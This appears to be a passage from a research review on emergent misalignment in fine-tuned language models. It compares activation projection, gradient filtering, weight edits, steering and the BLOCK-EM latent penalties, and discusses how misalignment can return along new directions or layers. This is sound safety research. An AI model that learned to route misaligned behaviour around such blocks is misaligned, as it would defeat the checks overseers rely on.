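Projecting the subspace out of the activations reduced the number of misaligned answers to 0 out of 2,100 and raised coherence from 86 to 96. After a second pass over the data, the misalignment rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection. The rate was 0.0% for a model trained on extreme-sports advice. It was also 0.0% when the subspace's overlap with the assistant direction was removed.

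The random control's 27.5% is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and it holds a much smaller share of the activations than the persona subspace does. Removing a different subspace that also holds a large share might have prevented misalignment too.

The last column shows a bigger problem. Nadaf had required the rate of bad financial advice to stay within 5 points of the baseline, but it fell by 90 points. A model that hasn't learned to give bad financial advice has nothing to generalize from. The two columns also aren't independent, since both come from the same alignment score, with a threshold of 50 for financial advice and 30 for everything else. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

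Misalignment could also have formed along other directions without showing up in the test. Suppose the original model has a component of −3 along the persona subspace, toward caution. This component is added to all other contributions, and answers turn bad when the sum is above 0.5. During training, the projection sets the component to 0, so the model can fit the bad advice by adding 1 along some other direction. Once the projection is off, the sum is −2 and the model behaves well. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would reveal the misalignment. Without that test, the 0.0% shows that the projection prevents misalignment in the model people would use, but not that the model had no other directions available.

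### Why filtering the weight gradient did nothing

An adapter's update to a weight matrix is a product BA, and the columns of B determine which directions it can write to. Nadaf replaced the gradient of B at each step with

∇B → (I − UUᵀ)∇B

where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the persona subspaces of all three layers, at most 12 dimensions in total. The filter is meant to keep the trained matrices from learning to write along the subspace. They can still write along other directions that later layers convert into a persona component, as the rank-one adapter that Soligo and colleagues studied does. Projecting the activations removes the persona component whatever produced it, which probably explains why only that version worked.

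Nadaf also tried blocking directions that fine-tuning does write to, using the eight-dimensional "write core" built from the weight changes in three misaligned models. Without a constraint, 17.1% of the squared size of the B matrices lay in the core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. The constraint cut this to 0.08%, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. With about 700 answers per model, a difference that small could easily be sampling error.

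A more sensitive measure did show an effect. Nadaf's margin is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer to the same prompt. It fell by 0.54 nats (units of natural logarithm) with the write core blocked and by 0.15 with a random core blocked. Blocking the write core also had a much larger side effect. A similar margin for writing capable villains and other bad characters on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while it was 9.56 with the random core blocked.

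Fine-tuning can therefore produce nearly as much misalignment without writing to the eight directions it normally uses most. This is weak evidence about how many directions later layers read, because writing to many different directions can affect the same reading direction.

### Injecting the subspace into the original model

In a companion test, Nadaf took the original model, with no fine-tuning, and added

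h → h + α·s·u

at the same three layers while it generated answers. Here u is the leading direction of the persona subspace at that layer and s is the typical length of an activation there, so α = 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

| Strength α | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
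| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

At α = 0.30, the original model gave misaligned answers more often than the fine-tuned one (45.4% versus 27.7%). A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any strength up to 0.30. The rate of misaligned answers fell at 0.50 because most answers became incoherent. Of the few that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned.

The injection used one direction per layer, while the projection during training removed up to four. Nadaf did not try projecting out only the leading direction during training, so removing the others may have been unnecessary. So four is at best an upper bound on the number of dimensions per layer that the projection must remove.

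### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf also tried to remove the persona subspace by editing weights, without further training. All three attempts relied on the margin, and Nadaf did not have the edited model generate answers in any of them.

The first edit tested whether a general disposition toward misalignment is separate from the ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf extracted a direction for the disposition, subtracted the part it shared with directions for quoting villains, and edited six weight matrices of the original model so that they could not write along the remaining direction. If the two were separable, the edit should have lowered the misalignment margin more than the margin for portraying bad characters. It lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 nats and the portrayal margin by 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance.

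The second edit, the subtraction described earlier, removed the persona component from the weight changes of three finished model organisms. It did not selectively reduce misalignment either.

For the third edit, Nadaf prevented the same six matrices from writing anywhere in the persona subspace, then injected the leading direction as before. The misalignment margin passed its threshold at the same strength, α = 0.15, with and without the edit, and it rose 21% faster in the edited model as the strength increased. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

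Nadaf describes the signal as having re-formed, but the model wasn't trained between the edit and the second extraction, so its weights could not have changed in that time. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 writing matrices, so the other 90 could still write to the subspace. The injection test was also unlikely to succeed, because the injected vector goes straight into the residual stream, where later layers can read it as before. Both results show that the edit was incomplete. They are not evidence of another misalignment dimension.

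### BLOCK-EM: penalizing selected features

A penalty discourages a model from using certain directions without making it impossible. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized features of a sparse autoencoder, which they call latents, at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose the latents by comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice:

1. On 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment, find the 250 latents whose average activation rose most in the fine-tuned copy and the 250 whose activation fell most.
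2. Steer the original model with each latent to see whether misalignment appears, and steer the fine-tuned copy the opposite way to see whether it decreases. Keep the latents with the strongest effects.
3. For each remaining latent, find the largest effect it can have while at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and select the best 20.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the term is

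λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

averaged over the tokens of the training answers, where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. For latents that fall with misalignment, z and z₀ trade places. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, and λ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to 29 new prompts were misaligned after one pass over the financial data. Two judge models scored severity from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned, so these rates aren't comparable with Nadaf's. The rate was 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Training only the layers up to layer 20 gave a better trade-off, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little change in coherence. Penalizing 20 random latents had no effect.

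Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the training data covered other subjects, such as health and law. On average across six domains, a penalty of λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%, while bad advice within the training domain fell by only about 4% in relative terms. So the model did learn the narrow behavior here, which makes this a better test of whether broad misalignment needs particular directions than Nadaf's projection.

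### How many latents the penalty needs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalized latents from 1 to 20 and saw misalignment drop sharply at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added just before the drop had little effect. They conclude that a small but non-trivial set of features mediates misalignment.

A single readout direction could produce both results. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the behavior depends only on the component along v = (1, 1, 1)/√3. With e₁ blocked, the model needs a vector 1.22 times as long to trigger the behavior, and with e₁ and e₂ blocked, it needs one 1.73 times as long. With all three axes blocked, it can't trigger the behavior at all. The sharp drop comes at the third axis, but blocking e₃ alone would have no more effect than blocking e₁ alone. The number of latents blocked when the drop occurs therefore depends on how the autoencoder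 divides up the readout direction, and could be 13 even if the removal dimension is one.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model was no longer raising the blocked latents on the training data.

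They considered three explanations: the latents had changed meaning, the model had switched to other directions at layer 20, or the later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, had learned to produce misalignment on their own. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately, which is some evidence against the first explanation but doesn't show that each latent still does the same thing.

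Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so it doesn't depend on changes there. They then used activation patching to replace the retrained model's layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's activation for the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later layers kept their trained weights. In a separate test that patched only the prompt tokens, patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching later ones.

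The returning signal must therefore pass through layer 20 or depend on something that does. Patching doesn't reveal the signal's direction, because it replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation at once, which undoes every change fine-tuning made to it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the retrained model and found more latents at layer 20 that could induce and reduce misalignment. The new latents had an average combined effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. Blocking all 100 old and new latents together kept misalignment lower during longer training. These two rounds of finding and blocking latents are about the closest anyone has come to repeated ablation on a misaligned model. But blocking larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, so a comparison with 100 latents from the original search would help show whether the new ones mattered.

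The evidence that the 20 blocked latents' activations stayed low is also incomplete. The penalty covers only the training answers, which give financial advice, while the test prompts are about other subjects. The model could keep these activations low when giving financial advice and raise them on other subjects. The second search makes this less likely, since it used prompts designed to elicit misalignment and found other latents. Measuring the 20 blocked latents on the test prompts would be a more direct check.

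Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in *Persona Vectors*, where they penalized a direction for a character trait during training and the model came to represent the trait along other directions. This could also happen with a single readout direction if the penalized direction only partly overlapped with the one that later layers read.

### Penalties, projections and steering

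A penalty raises the loss when the model uses certain directions, but it doesn't restrict the others. A penalty near zero therefore doesn't mean that the block succeeded, because the model may have learned the behavior through an unpenalized direction. A projection removes the chosen directions entirely but also leaves the others unrestricted, so in principle a model could learn the behavior despite either method.

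Misalignment returned on the second pass in BLOCK-EM but not in Nadaf's experiment. This could be because projections work better than penalties, because Nadaf's subspace covered the readout better, because blocking three layers works better than blocking one, or because a model that has lost the narrow behavior has nothing to generalize. Neither study applied a penalty and a projection to the same directions in the same model.

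Projecting out directions during fine-tuning can reduce misalignment without eliminating it. Drake and Eberstadt describe work by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who projected out selected directions during fine-tuning and, like Nadaf, tested the model without the projection. This reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

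Steering a model away from a behavior during training can make that behavior more common. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from its misalignment direction. Over three runs, misaligned answers rose from an average of 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

Their explanation is that the optimizer compensates for the steering. For example, if fitting the data takes a component of 3 along v, and steering subtracts 4, the weights have to add 7. When the steering stops, the model has more than twice the component it needed. Steering toward misalignment should then help, because it supplies the component and the weights need to change less. Drake and Eberstadt report that Chen and colleagues used this successfully. Projection does not cause this compensation, because it sets the component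 to zero however much the weights add. If this explanation is right, the extra misalignment lies along the original direction and does not increase the number of directions.

### What a return means for the count

Judging the answers alone doesn't show how misalignment came back. Finding out requires measurements inside the model, preferably on the same prompts that produce the misaligned answers.

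| How misalignment returns | What to look for | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding in the same subspace | The old directions are active again, and ablating them still works | None |
| Moving to new directions | The old directions stay quiet, and ablating new ones at the same layer works | More directions can carry misalignment |
| Moving to other layers | Restoring the original activations at the blocked layer doesn't help | None by itself |

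Nadaf's gradient filter probably failed because fine-tuning rebuilt the persona component in the same subspace, but confirming this would require measuring that component in the filtered model. If so, a new search would find the same directions again, as with the incomplete weight edit.

BLOCK-EM provides the best evidence that a model moves to new directions when training penalizes the old ones. But it shows what a model can learn to use under that penalty, which is closer to a steering count than to a removal dimension. A model trained without the penalty may never have used the new directions. The old and new latents could also feed a single readout. To rule this out, researchers would have to find misalignment that persists when they ablate the readout of the old latents, and then apply the test of representational independence from the refusal experiments.

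If the signal moves to other layers, adding up the dimensions found at each layer would count it more than once. For example, the subspaces that Nadaf's projection removed at three layers together span twelve dimensions, but these could still carry the same few signals, which each layer passes on in a new form.
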